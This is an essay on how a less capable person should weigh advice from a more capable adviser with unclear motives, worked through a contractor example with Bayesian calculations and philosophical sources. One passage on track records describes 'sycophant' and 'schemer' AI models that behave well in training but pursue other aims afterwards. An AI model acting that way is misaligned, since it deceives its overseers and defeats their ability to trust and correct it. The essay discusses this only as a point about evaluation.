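# Taking advice from someone more capable whose motives are unclear

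## The problem: an adviser who knows more and has prepared for your objections

People often have to decide whether to follow advice from someone who knows more than they do and may want something different. Philosophers treat this as part of the epistemology of testimony, which studies when one person's word gives another a reason to believe. Economists model it as a game between an informed player and an uninformed one, and psychologists run experiments on it.

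A homeowner notices a crack in his wall and calls a contractor. She inspects the wall and the cellar and tells him that the foundations are sinking and need an expensive repair. He has doubts. He says the house has stood for eighty years, and she replies that last summer's drought shrank the clay underneath it. He points out that the house next door has no crack, and she says that house has no willow beside it drawing water out of the ground. He asks whether the work could wait a year, and she says it could, but it would then cost twice as much. Her answers are all plausible, but he can't check any of them, and she clearly had each one ready before he spoke.

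The contractor is the *adviser*, the more capable party, who recommends a belief or an action. The homeowner is the *receiver*, the less capable party, who must decide whether to follow the advice. Capable here means capable in the matter at hand, so the homeowner may be a surgeon and still be the less capable party. His doubts about the age of the house and the neighbours' wall are *anticipated objections*, which are objections the adviser had prepared to answer before the receiver raised them. If he signs the contract because she recommends it, without checking her reasons, he shows *deference*, which means adopting the adviser's judgment because it is the adviser's.

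Her ready answers do little to settle the matter by themselves, because a contractor who has sold two hundred needless repairs has heard all the same doubts as one who has fixed two hundred sinking houses. The next section covers how much weight to give an argument you can't refute.

### Competence and motive

The homeowner doesn't know whether the contractor is competent enough to tell a sinking foundation from a harmless crack. He also doesn't know her *motive*, meaning what she wants him to do or believe, and why. Her motive may match his interest, since plenty of contractors want to fix houses that need fixing.

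In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle traced bad advice to three causes. Some speakers lack good sense and form a false opinion. Others form a true opinion, but bad character keeps them from saying what they think. Others are sensible and upright but lack goodwill toward their listeners, so they may fail to recommend the course they know to be best. This last cause is easy to overlook, since a contractor who never lies might still not bother to mention that a new drainpipe could solve the problem for a fiftieth of the price.

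Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) say in *Epistemic Vigilance* that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, and they count indifference as well as malice as a failure of benevolence. They think motive is the larger worry. Other people are on average mistaken no more often than we are, and they know things we don't, so relying even blindly on their competence would tend to benefit us. But their interests rarely match ours exactly. A listener normally benefits only if a message is true and relevant, while a speaker benefits if it has the intended effect, whether or not it is true. They add that when a truth and a falsehood would work equally well for the speaker, the truth is usually easier to manage.

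Motive matters even more when the adviser is much more capable, because the receiver has already granted most of the competence. Motive also determines whether that competence counts for or against the adviser. *When It's Bad to Be Friendly and Smart* (Landy, Piazza and Goodwin, 2016) found that people see competence as a good quality in others only if those others are moral. Chicago Booth's *Morality*, a summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which participants imagined moral and immoral acquaintances, and wanted the moral ones to be competent and the immoral ones not to be. Landy and colleagues propose that this is because morality indicates what a person is likely to intend, and competence indicates how likely the person is to carry it out. These findings don't prove that the preference is sensible, but in the contractor's case it clearly is.

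A contractor who wants to sell repairs regardless of need, but knows little about foundations, will sometimes recommend the work for a house that really is sinking, by accident. At other times she will point to a crack that any builder could recognise as old plaster. A skilled contractor with the same aim is harder to catch, because she knows which sound houses look like failing ones, what the homeowner will ask, and roughly how many years will pass before anyone digs down to look. The same knowledge would make her more useful to the homeowner if she were honest.

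### What the recommendation is worth as evidence

The *likelihood ratio* is the standard measure of how strongly an observation bears on a question. For advice, it is the probability of the observation if the advice is good, divided by its probability if the advice is bad. A ratio of 1 means the observation carries no information. The receiver multiplies the ratio by the odds he assigned beforehand to get his updated odds.

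Suppose that one cracked house in five really needs the repair, so the homeowner starts with odds of 1 to 4. An ordinary honest contractor recommends the repair for 90% of the houses that need it and, by mistake, for 10% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio of her recommendation is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds become 9 to 4, which is a probability of about 69%. (All the numbers are invented for illustration.)

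Now let the motive be uncertain. With probability *s* the contractor is a pure seller, who recommends the repair to everybody. If *a* and *b* are the rates at which an honest contractor recommends it for failing and for sound houses, the ratio becomes

LR = [(1 − *s*)*a* + *s*] / [(1 − *s*)*b* + *s*].

The table gives this ratio and the resulting probability that the house needs the repair, for the ordinary contractor and a nearly faultless one.

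| Chance that she is a pure seller | Ordinary skill (90% and 10%) | Nearly faultless (99% and 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0, so 69% | 99, so 96% |
| 10% | 4.8, so 54% | 9.1, so 69% |
| 50% | 1.7, so 30% | 2.0, so 33% |

The contractor's extra skill makes a great difference when the homeowner is sure she is honest, but almost none when he thinks her honesty is an even bet. As her skill approaches perfection, the ratio approaches 1/*s* and can't go higher, so at *s* = 50% even an infallible contractor's word can at most double the odds. A 10% chance that she is a seller is enough to make a nearly faultless contractor's word count for only as much as that of an ordinary contractor he fully trusts.

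The recommendation should also change what he thinks of her. In the 50% row, an honest contractor of ordinary skill would recommend the repair for 26% of cracked houses, while a seller would recommend it for all of them. He should therefore raise the probability that she is a seller from 50% to about 79%. *Mechanisms of mistrust* calls this a dual learning problem, in which the receiver has to learn about the matter at issue and the source's trustworthiness at the same time, often from the same messages.

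There is some evidence that people reason roughly this way. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) built a Bayesian network (a model that links several uncertain quantities by their probabilities) that treats expertise and trustworthiness as separate factors. In two experiments, participants rated how convincing a claim was after an expert had backed it, and their ratings broadly fitted the model's predictions. This doesn't show that people would reach the right answer with their own house at stake.

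### Advisers whose errors the receiver cannot predict

The calculation treats competence as a matter of degree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, has a term for the far end of the scale. As Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines it, an agent is *efficient*, relative to a given person and within a given domain, if it never makes a real error that the person can systematically predict in advance. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia with much material on the safety of advanced AI.)

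*Epistemic* efficiency concerns estimates. An epistemically efficient adviser may be badly wrong, but the receiver can't predict in which direction. Arbital's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence wouldn't know the exact figure, but nobody should expect to know that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could use any reasoning that revealed the error and correct the estimate itself. If *A* is the adviser's estimate and *X* the true value, then the expected value of *A* − *X*, given everything the receiver knows, is zero. The prices of heavily traded shares are a familiar comparison. They sometimes turn out to be wrong and correct sharply, but someone who claims to predict 10% monthly moves reliably is almost certainly mistaken.

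*Instrumental* efficiency concerns choices. An instrumentally efficient agent's strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy that the receiver can think of. Suppose that the receiver expects such an agent to do X and then notices that Y would serve its goals better. He should conclude that the agent won't do X, or, if it does X anyway, that Y has a hidden flaw or X a hidden merit. This takes away a common comfort. "If she were cheating me, she would have told a smoother story" is weak reassurance against an efficient cheat, since a slightly rough story may work better on people who reason in just that way. (A later section deals with advisers who can predict the receiver's reactions.)

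Chess engines illustrate the problem well. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares an engine from 1985 with one from 2015. The older engine might lose to a fairly strong amateur, and a human could notice quirks in its play, such as moving its queen more often than winning required. An ordinary player can find no such habits in the newer one. If one of its moves looks weak to him, he should infer that the move is stronger than he thought, or that the one he preferred is weaker. According to the Future of Life Institute, professional Go players similarly thought that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals, was making mistakes. It did not play perfectly, but they could not tell where its play was imperfect.

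A strange move by a strong engine is probably a good move for the side the engine is playing for. If the engine is your opponent and leaves a bishop undefended, its strength is a reason *not* to take the bishop. But if it is advising you and recommends giving up your own bishop for no visible gain, its strength is a reason to do it. If you don't know which side it is playing for, you can be certain that the move is excellent for that side and still not know whether to make it. Suppose the engine is on your side with probability *p*, and following its advice gains you *g* if it is and loses you *l* if it isn't. Following the advice is better on average when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*. A stronger engine makes both *g* and *l* larger but doesn't change *p*.

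The same gap exists between the contractor's private estimate of the cost and her quotation. If her estimate is efficient relative to the homeowner, he cannot improve on it. He can still predict that she will quote a higher figure, because she gains from the difference. Efficiency rules out predictable errors in an adviser's beliefs, but not in the advice she gives.

Few real advisers come near this standard, and those only in narrow domains. Arbital notes that even when chess programs were far above human level, some of their apparent blunders were real mistakes. An ordinary player should treat such a program as efficient, but a grandmaster with hours to study the position need not. Companies clearly fall short, because a share price often jumps when a firm corrects a mistake that outsiders had recognised for years. One commenter on the page guesses that when Google Maps seems to be sending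 you somewhere stupid, there's about a 40% chance that it really is. Another doubts that the concept of efficiency matters much, since the systems people worry about are smarter than us in some ways but not all, and the safety problem doesn't change in kind once they become smarter in every way. The reply concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs.

That seems right for the contractor too. She knows far more about foundations, but the homeowner may know that the crack appeared the week a neighbour dug a trench, and the contractor may not have asked. Efficiency is useful here mainly as a limiting case, in which the receiver has no such advantages and is left with only the question of motive.

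### Where the receiver can look for help

The homeowner has four things to go on: the contractor's arguments, her answers to his questions, her interests, and her track record.

In a lecture summarised in PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*, Sperber describes argumentation as a way past the limits of trust, because an audience that doubts a speaker's good faith or competence may still accept an argument whose soundness it can assess. The homeowner can't fully assess the argument he is given. He can follow the step from shrinking clay to sinking walls, but he can't tell whether there is clay under his house. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* describes what laypeople usually do instead, which is to decide whom to believe. Deferring uncritically exposes them to the expert's honest mistakes and to selfish motives, such as a commercial interest.

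Questioning lets the receiver choose what the adviser has to address, but it does little to help the receiver spot a lie from the adviser's manner. Sperber and colleagues review a large literature in which people, including trained observers, have great difficulty detecting lies from non-verbal behaviour, even when the liars are three years old. They also describe an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which judgments of trustworthiness made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with judgments made with unlimited time. This shows that people form such impressions quickly, but not that the impressions are correct. If questions help, it has to be through the content of the answers.

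An adviser's interests are often easier to see than their honesty, and those interests change with the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. The homeowner could pay a surveyor who does no repairs.

A track record compares past advice with how things turned out, but advisers with different motives can have the same record for a while. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* quotes an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it based on an interview or a work trial, with no résumés or references. *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us* describes the three types of AI model behind her analogy. "Saints" care about doing what people really want, "sycophants" only want people to say they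 did a good job, and "schemers" have other aims. All three would produce the same output in training but could behave very differently afterwards.

Theory can show what a rational receiver should conclude from each of these under stated assumptions, but not whether real advisers and receivers meet those assumptions. Experiments can compare receivers' decisions with a known right answer, though usually at low stakes. Field records capture real stakes and motives but often lack an independent check on whether the advice was good.

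## What an argument is worth when you cannot refute it

In the previous section, the homeowner was about 30% sure that his house needed the repair after hearing a recommendation from a contractor who had an even chance of being a pure seller. Suppose they now argue about it, and he can't find a flaw in anything she says. How much should that change his estimate?

### The central calculation

It depends on how often he would end up stumped if the house were sound. Suppose the house does need the repair. Most of what she tells him is then true, and the chance that he finds no flaw in it is 0.95. (It isn't 1, because he may mistake a correct step for an error.) If the house is sound and she is an ordinary contractor who makes up her answers as she goes, some of his doubts will catch her out, and the chance that he finds no flaw is only 0.40. By Bayes' rule,

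P(good advice | no flaw found) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.285 / 0.565 ≈ 0.50.

Failing to refute her has taken him from 30% to an even chance. Now suppose that she has anticipated every objection he is going to raise. If the house is sound, he will still find no flaw with probability 0.95, and the sum becomes

0.285 / (0.285 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.285 / 0.95 = 0.30.

The likelihood ratio is 1 with the prepared contractor, compared with about 2.4 with the ordinary one. The prepared contractor's argument therefore gives him no reason to change his original estimate, even though he may have heard the same words from both.

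In the ordinary case, his search for flaws was useful because he had about a 43% chance of finding one, which would have cut the probability to 3%. With the prepared contractor, he learns nothing even if he seems to find a flaw, because that happens in 5% of cases whatever the state of the house. More objections of the same kind won't help either, because each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so leaves the probability unchanged.

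Usually he won't know how well she has prepared. If he gives an even chance that a contractor with bad advice has all her answers ready, the 0.40 becomes 0.675 and he ends at 38%. The ratio can also drop below 1. True stories about old houses tend to have loose ends, so an honest contractor might have only a 0.80 chance of answering all his doubts, while a practised seller might have a 0.99 chance. In that case, hearing her answer them all lowers the probability to 26%.

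### Whether false arguments convince as often as true ones

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a friend's complaint that most people lack the skill of believing arguments, so they reject a conclusion even after someone has proved it to them. Alexander came to think that most people are right to do this. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped by reading other cranks. Their arguments seemed just as unanswerable, but their theories contradicted one another, since Noah's flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history,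 and went back to believing the professors.

He calls this refusal to weigh arguments *epistemic learned helplessness*, and defends it as correct Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, the fact that an argument convinces him is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep his prior.

That inference is sound, and it is the calculation above with 0.95 in both places. Its premise is an empirical claim, though, and Alexander's support for it is narrow. If five incompatible theories all convince a reader, at least four of them are wrong, so the reader is easy to convince on that subject. But Alexander was reading some of the best work in the genre. He never saw the false theories that were too weak to fill a persuasive book, and he would need to count those too before saying that false arguments are as convincing as true ones.

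dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, makes a similar point. A convincing argument is hard to construct, and for many false claims a clever person with ordinary resources can't manage it, so a convincing case is at least weak evidence. The essay offers no data, but the reasoning seems right for ordinary advisers. If the prepared contractor leaves him stumped 85% of the time when she is wrong, and not 95%, he ends at 32%. It works less well if she can choose her customers. A contractor who recommends the repair only where she has a good story will convince him every time. Whatever he can learn from her, he has then learned from the fact that she recommended anything at all.

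Alexander writes that he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that such an argument is right, which goes further than the arithmetic supports. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the homeowner's probability at 30%, which is a good reason to keep looking into it.

He limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other matters. He also acknowledges that the policy can protect false beliefs, since in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. People who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become cranks, but only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. A law student commenting on the essay cites *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. Nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for it, and the one dissenting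 justice, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. The student adds that Butler was wrong about everything else and may just have been lucky. A single case chosen for its outcome can't show that people who resist convincing arguments are usually right.

An adviser can become this well prepared without meaning to deceive anyone. *The hazards of arguing against bad takes* describes a man who announced, fifteen minutes into a conversation, that he had already had this exact argument dozens of times and nobody had ever found a flaw. The author realised that this was true, and would have been true even if the man's claim was completely wrong. Most objectors have thought about the subject far less than he has, so they raise the same few points. Each time, he adds to what the essay calls a dialogue tree, a store of ready replies like a chess player's memorised openings. He also grows more confident, because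 his belief keeps surviving. A sincere contractor may be in the same position. (One reader of the essay doubts that this is common, and puts most of his own frustrating arguments down to misunderstanding.)

### Filtered evidence

Suppose now that the homeowner can check what the contractor tells him, and it is all true. There is clay under the house, last summer was dry, and willows do draw water from the ground. He still has a problem, because she chose which facts to mention. *Filtered evidence* consists of true facts selected by someone who had already decided what they should support.

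Yudkowsky's standard example, in *The Bottom Line*, is an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs help indicate which one. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and omits every sign that favours A. Nothing he adds above the last line can change how often such last lines are true. His conclusion is evidence of who bid more. A curious inquirer who lists all the signs on both boxes and then writes down 85% has produced evidence about the diamond, because different signs would have led her to a different number.

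The blue stamp is really there, so the buyer still has to decide how much weight to give it. Yudkowsky (2007) says in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that he should take into account that a speaker with a certain rule for choosing what to say chose to say this. His example is a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one, with the two biases equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker picked those flips. Here is the arithmetic for some possible rules.

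| The speaker's rule | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pick three flips before looking, and report them whatever they show | 8 | 89% |
| Name three heads whenever there are at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Name every head there was | 1/16 | 6% |

A speaker with a hundred flips to choose from could name three heads with either coin, so the ratio would be almost exactly 1. The contractor is in the same position if you can find a few facts about any old house that suggest it is sinking.

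The listener can still compare the case he hears with the case he would expect. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky says the listener's probability should start at 50%, rise with each point the clever arguer makes, and drop sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because the listener then knows that no more points are coming. A commenter called g adds that even opening points can count against the arguer if they are poor, since people usually lead with their best. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models each argument as a draw from a normal distribution and assumes that the speaker holds some draws back. A listener who allows for this can rightly doubt a claim more after hearing a weak argument for it.

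This only works if the listener knows which side the speaker is on. Another commenter points out that a clever arguer secretly paid by the owner of box B could make a deliberately weak case for box A. It also fails against a contractor who always makes a case exactly as good as the one he would expect to have if the house were sinking. The section on an adviser's interests covers economists' disclosure models, which describe when a listener should count silence against a speaker.

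Courts deal with filtering by hearing two opposing sides, so that someone has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but worse for problems with many sides. He also warns against using "that argument was filtered" to dismiss anything unwelcome. Someone who already knows the best arguments for his own side has no reason to suspect that others are being held back, and a blue stamp on box B is still evidence. The homeowner has much more reason for suspicion, because he is hearing about foundations for the first time and from only one person.

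### Staying unmoved when you think you know

A homeowner who stays at 30% doesn't claim to know anything. Philosophers have also asked what to do if you know a claim is true and then hear an argument against it.

The puzzle comes from a 1972 lecture by the logician Saul Kripke, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman put it into print. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the reasoning. If you know that something is true, you know that any evidence against it is misleading. You should disregard evidence you know is misleading. So once you know something, you can disregard all future evidence against it. Suppose you know your car is in the car park, and a reliable colleague tells you he saw one just like it being towed away. By this argument you can dismiss his report, then the phone call from the towing company, and then the empty space where you left the car.

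Harman answers that new evidence can change what you know. Before your colleague spoke, you knew that any such report would be misleading. Now that you have heard him, you may no longer know where the car is, in which case you no longer know that he is wrong. Most epistemologists accepted this, but Kripke noted that a quick-thinking dogmatist could still avoid your colleague altogether. But the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that gathering evidence, rather than avoiding it, maximises expected value if doing so takes almost no time, effort or money. His result assumes that you will give the evidence its proper weight, which Alexander wouldn't trust himself to do with pseudohistory, and listening to a persuasive contractor can take an evening.

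The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an auditor who expects to receive a biased list of facts and ignores it when it comes. This is reasonable because she has learned something about the list. The truism that evidence against the truth is misleading would not be enough to justify ignoring it. Likewise, the homeowner can reasonably dismiss the contractor's arguments only after learning something about those arguments.

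Jeremy Fantl defends a form of dogmatism in his book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). For Fantl, you are open-minded toward an argument if you are willing to be significantly persuaded by it after spending time on it, finding its steps compelling and failing to locate a flaw. He argues that you can still know something controversial after meeting an argument against it that you can't fault. According to Gregory Stoutenburg's review of the book, Fantl reasons that clever people with an interest in the matter could easily produce such an argument against a true claim, so meeting one shouldn't surprise you and, because it is unsurprising, it has little force as evidence.

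This follows from Bayes' rule, because an observation can't raise the probability of a claim above its prior divided by the probability of the observation. The prepared contractor was 95% likely to stump the homeowner, so being stumped couldn't have raised the homeowner's confidence above 0.30 / 0.95, or about 32%. Fantl adds that amateurs are often safer than experts here, since they should expect to be stumped. In the calculation, the homeowner's ignorance can raise the 0.40 to 0.95 even if the contractor hasn't prepared.

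Fantl concludes from this that if you know an argument is misleading, you shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly. The obvious objection is that the rule also protects false beliefs, because someone who wrongly thinks he knows will follow it just as confidently and ignore the arguments that could have corrected him. Fantl replies that the rule covers only what people really know, that advice can be true and still hard to follow, and that most substantive norms have the same problem. He grants that you would stop knowing that Washington was the first US president if a large number of historians testified on television that he wasn't. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews responds that by Fantl's own rule you should have changed the channel before the historians began, which it calls "ostrich epistemology".

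The same reviewer argues that if you are too much of an amateur to judge the arguments against your belief, you probably couldn't judge the ones that led you to it either. HeFirst imagines a novice and an expert who both know something and then meet an apparently flawless argument against it. The expert is more surprised and stops knowing, while the novice goes on knowing, even after he sees that the expert has given up. The reviewer thinks this can't be right, and it does seem a serious problem. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, also questions whether being an amateur helps. The reviewer thinks a layman can ignore a clever argument against a law of logic because he has reason to believe that most expert logicians do find fault with it. The question then becomes whom to believe, which the next section takes up.

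Stoutenburg concludes that we must choose between dogmatism and scepticism about ordinary controversial claims. Working with probabilities makes the choice less stark. The homeowner can give the contractor's argument no weight, because he would have lost it whether or not his house was sound, and still give a surveyor's report a great deal. But if he is 95% sure that his house is sound, and is wrong, he will stay at 95% however well a prepared contractor argues, so only something other than her arguments could correct him.

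### Warnings about the other side

The contractor can also prepare the homeowner for what other people will say. She might tell him, "A surveyor will say it's only old plaster. They say that about every crack." This is *evidential preemption*, which means warning a receiver of opposing evidence in advance so that it will move him less when it comes. (The similarly named preemption thesis, that an authority's judgment should replace your own reasons, belongs to the next section.)

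Begby (2021) argues in *Evidential Preemption* that such a warning can change both what the listener later believes and what it is rational for him to believe. It can inoculate an audience against the truth, and Begby calls its manipulative use "epistemic grooming". But he thinks it can also help people of limited ability work through complicated evidence, as when a good doctor tells a patient what he will find online. His book *Prejudice* argues more broadly that in a badly distorted setting there may be no rational path to true belief.

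In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Butzer (2024) sets out two of Begby's arguments. The first is that whatever justifies me in trusting your word also justifies me in trusting your view of the evidence as a whole, including the part you say is misleading. The second is the Bayesian argument that the less probable a piece of evidence is, the more it can change our beliefs. If you warn me to expect opposing evidence, that evidence becomes probable, so I needn't change my mind much when it arrives.

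The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects with a case in which two experts, Smith and Jones, would each warn me against the other. A coin toss decides which one I meet first. If warnings worked as Begby claims, I would end up believing whichever expert the coin picked, and Kelly thinks that would be irrational. He also appeals to the principle that the order in which I get evidence shouldn't affect what it is reasonable for me to believe.

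Begby concedes the coin case but has what he calls a hunch that order may matter when some of the evidence is about other evidence. He thinks preemption works best when I have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones. Jones will seem sincere and credible when I meet him, and without Smith's warning I might have had to lower my confidence.

Butzer replies that I should lower my confidence in Smith's claim when Smith warns me about Jones, because Smith has just told me that a seemingly credible person disagrees. When Jones later speaks, my confidence should change little, since I have already taken his disagreement into account. Similarly, if a stranger tells me that it's 2 PM but that other people may say it's 4 PM, I have reason to trust her less than if she had simply said 2 PM. A law professor's warning that others will disagree shouldn't make me discount an equally eminent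 professor. It may seem to help me discount the opinions of people in a bar, but I would have done that anyway.

Butzer seems right about warnings that only predict disagreement. But the contractor also claims that surveyors call every house sound, which would matter if it were true. Suppose the homeowner thinks there is a 30% chance that his house is sinking, and that an honest surveyor calls 90% of sound houses sound, but also 10% of sinking ones. If an honest surveyor calls the house sound, the chance that it is sinking falls to about 5%. If surveyors say this about every house, the verdict is no evidence and the chance stays at 30%. If the homeowner gives the contractor an even chance of being right about surveyors, it falls to about 20%. (This treats her honesty about surveyors as separate from her honesty about the house, though a seller would have reason to lie about both.) So a warning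 he has no way to test could remove much of the value of his best evidence. But he can test this one by asking some of the surveyor's past clients whether the surveyor ever found a sinking house.

### What can still tell good advice from bad

The homeowner needs an observation that is more likely in one case than in the other, and that the contractor can't make equally likely in both by preparing. The soil or the wall could provide one, because the contractor can't prepare them the way she can prepare for a conversation.

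He can check some things alone, but it matters who picks them. If she invites him to dig a hole and look for clay, he will find it, but so would most of his neighbours. If 95% of sinking houses and 80% of sound ones stand on clay, finding it raises his probability that the house is sinking from 30% to only 34%. He does better to look for a step that her whole account depends on. She blames last summer's drought, so a photograph from five years ago that shows the same crack would refute that, however good her answers were.

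He also shouldn't try to do this while she is standing there. *The hazards of arguing against bad takes* advises anyone facing a practised arguer to refuse to be rushed and, if the question is worth settling, to think about it carefully in their own time. A practised arguer can use replies worked out in advance, while he would need far more time to work out his own.

He could follow Alexander's example and hear out two more contractors. If one convincingly blames the drains and another the frost, he has learned how easily a wrong explanation of a crack can convince him. The result of the central calculation depended on this likelihood, which until now he had only guessed.

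Predictions are useful if they could fail. If shrinking clay opened the crack, it should narrow again as the clay swells over a wet winter, and he can check with a cheap gauge fixed across it. Suppose the crack moves noticeably in 80% of houses that are sinking and 10% of those that aren't. If it moves, his estimate that the house is sinking rises from 30% to 77%, and if it doesn't, his estimate drops to 9%. "The crack will still be there in spring" would come true whether or not the house is sinking, and a contractor who gets to choose her own predictions will choose ones like that.

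The contractor also argues against waiting for the result, saying that the repair will be twice as expensive in a year. Even if he believes her, waiting may be the better choice. If he repairs now, he is certain to pay today's price. If he waits and repairs only if the crack moves, he has a 31% chance of paying double, which averages 62% of today's price, and a 6% risk of missing a house that really is sinking. On these numbers, waiting is cheaper on average unless a miss would cost him more than about six times today's price.

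## Choosing whom to believe, and how far to defer

The homeowner can't judge the contractor's argument, so he might try to judge the contractor instead. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can check someone else's claim to knowledge, for example by telling a real doctor from a pretender. Socrates concludes that only another doctor could do this, which would mean that the only people who can pick a good adviser are those who hardly need one.

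In a 1985 paper, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on experts can be rational. A layman is worse than an expert at judging matters in the expert's field, so Hardwig concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself" (quoted in Lackey, *Experts and Peer Disagreement*). But he called this reliance blind, because the layman lacks the expert's reasons.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks this is too pessimistic. The homeowner may lack the contractor's reasons for believing that the house is sinking, but still have his own reasons to believe that hers are good. When a passer-by states a mathematical theorem, you have more reason to believe it if you recognise him as a mathematics professor than if he is nine years old, even when you can't prove the theorem yourself.

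### Five kinds of evidence about an adviser

Goldman asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar assessments, interests and biases, and track records. A contractor who knows the homeowner will judge her in these ways can prepare for each.

Arguments can help in two ways. In *direct* argumentative justification, the argument gives the listener good reason to believe its premises and to believe that they support its conclusion. The homeowner rarely gets this, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric: they belong to the expert's field, and the homeowner can't tell whether they are true. In *indirect* argumentative justification, the listener infers how much a speaker knows from how she argues. If the contractor has a rebuttal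 for everything a surveyor says, and the surveyor never has one for her, the best explanation may be that she knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

Goldman distinguishes this from debating skill, and he warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge because coached witnesses give them too. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks the problem is more basic. The audience isn't following the content, so a good coach would train an expert to answer every objection confidently, even when she has no real answer. This seems right, since the homeowner can tell that the contractor has offered a rebuttal, but not whether it answers the objection.

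Agreement from other experts looks safer, but it counts only so far as they are independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are exactly as reliable as he is, and yet hearing from a thousand of them adds nothing to hearing from him. He proves this with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim that the house is sinking, X the first contractor's saying so, and Y a second contractor's agreeing with her. The likelihood ratio for both opinions together is

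LR = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first factor is the value of her word alone, and the second is what his agreement adds. His agreement adds something only if he is more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong. If he always repeats what she says, both probabilities in the second factor are 1 and cancel out. They also cancel if he agrees with her 80% of the time whether she is right or wrong.

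The table applies this to an honest contractor of ordinary skill. In the first section, his recommendation alone raised the homeowner's estimate from 20% to 69%. The second contractor is equally skilled when he inspects the house himself.

| How the second contractor reaches his view | Ratio his agreement adds | Probability that the house is sinking |
|---|---|---|
| He inspects the house himself | 9 | 95% |
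| He inspects it half the time, and otherwise repeats her view | 1.7 | 80% |
| He agrees with her 80% of the time, whether or not she is right | 1 | 69% |
| He always repeats her view | 1 | 69% |

She can therefore pass this test by sending the homeowner to colleagues who take her word for it. They don't need to talk to one another if they have the same motive. Suppose that honest contractors judge independently, but there is a 10% chance that every local contractor recommends the repair to every customer. After one recommendation, the homeowner's estimate that the house is sinking is 54%, as in the first section, and a second raises it to 66%. But if all twenty contractors he asks recommend the repair, his estimate should fall back to 34%. Twenty honest contractors would all recommend it for a sinking house only 12% of the time, so their agreement suggests that local contractors recommend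 it to everyone.

Credentials are a form of agreement too, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. Guerrero describes several ways to exploit this, such as setting up sham institutions that hand out impressive titles, or passing off a real qualification in one field as one in a neighbouring field. The simplest way for a dishonest contractor to pass the test is to become properly qualified. Her licence is evidence that she can recognise a sinking foundation, but little evidence of whether she will tell the truth about one.

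An outsider can find out about interests more easily. Goldman says that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, you should trust the other more. He cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, which found that research reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when nonprofits sponsored them and 5% of the time when drug companies did. This doesn't prove that the companies' reports were wrong, since companies may prefer to pay for studies of their better drugs. But a doctor learns little from a company's favourable report if such reports are so rarely unfavourable.

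An adviser can make her interests look harmless. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, notes that the tobacco industry paid for research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. The contractor could recommend a surveyor who does no repairs but gets most of his work through her. Disclosure may not help much either. Guerrero points out that we already know that people who sell us things want us to buy them. (The next section covers what economists' models say about interests.)

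Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to believe her. Novices can sometimes check one without being experts themselves, because anyone may later be able to assess a claim that only experts can assess today. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but everyone in the street will know on the day. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, even if nobody else understands it. Luck is an unlikely explanation where there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands and the patient recovers.

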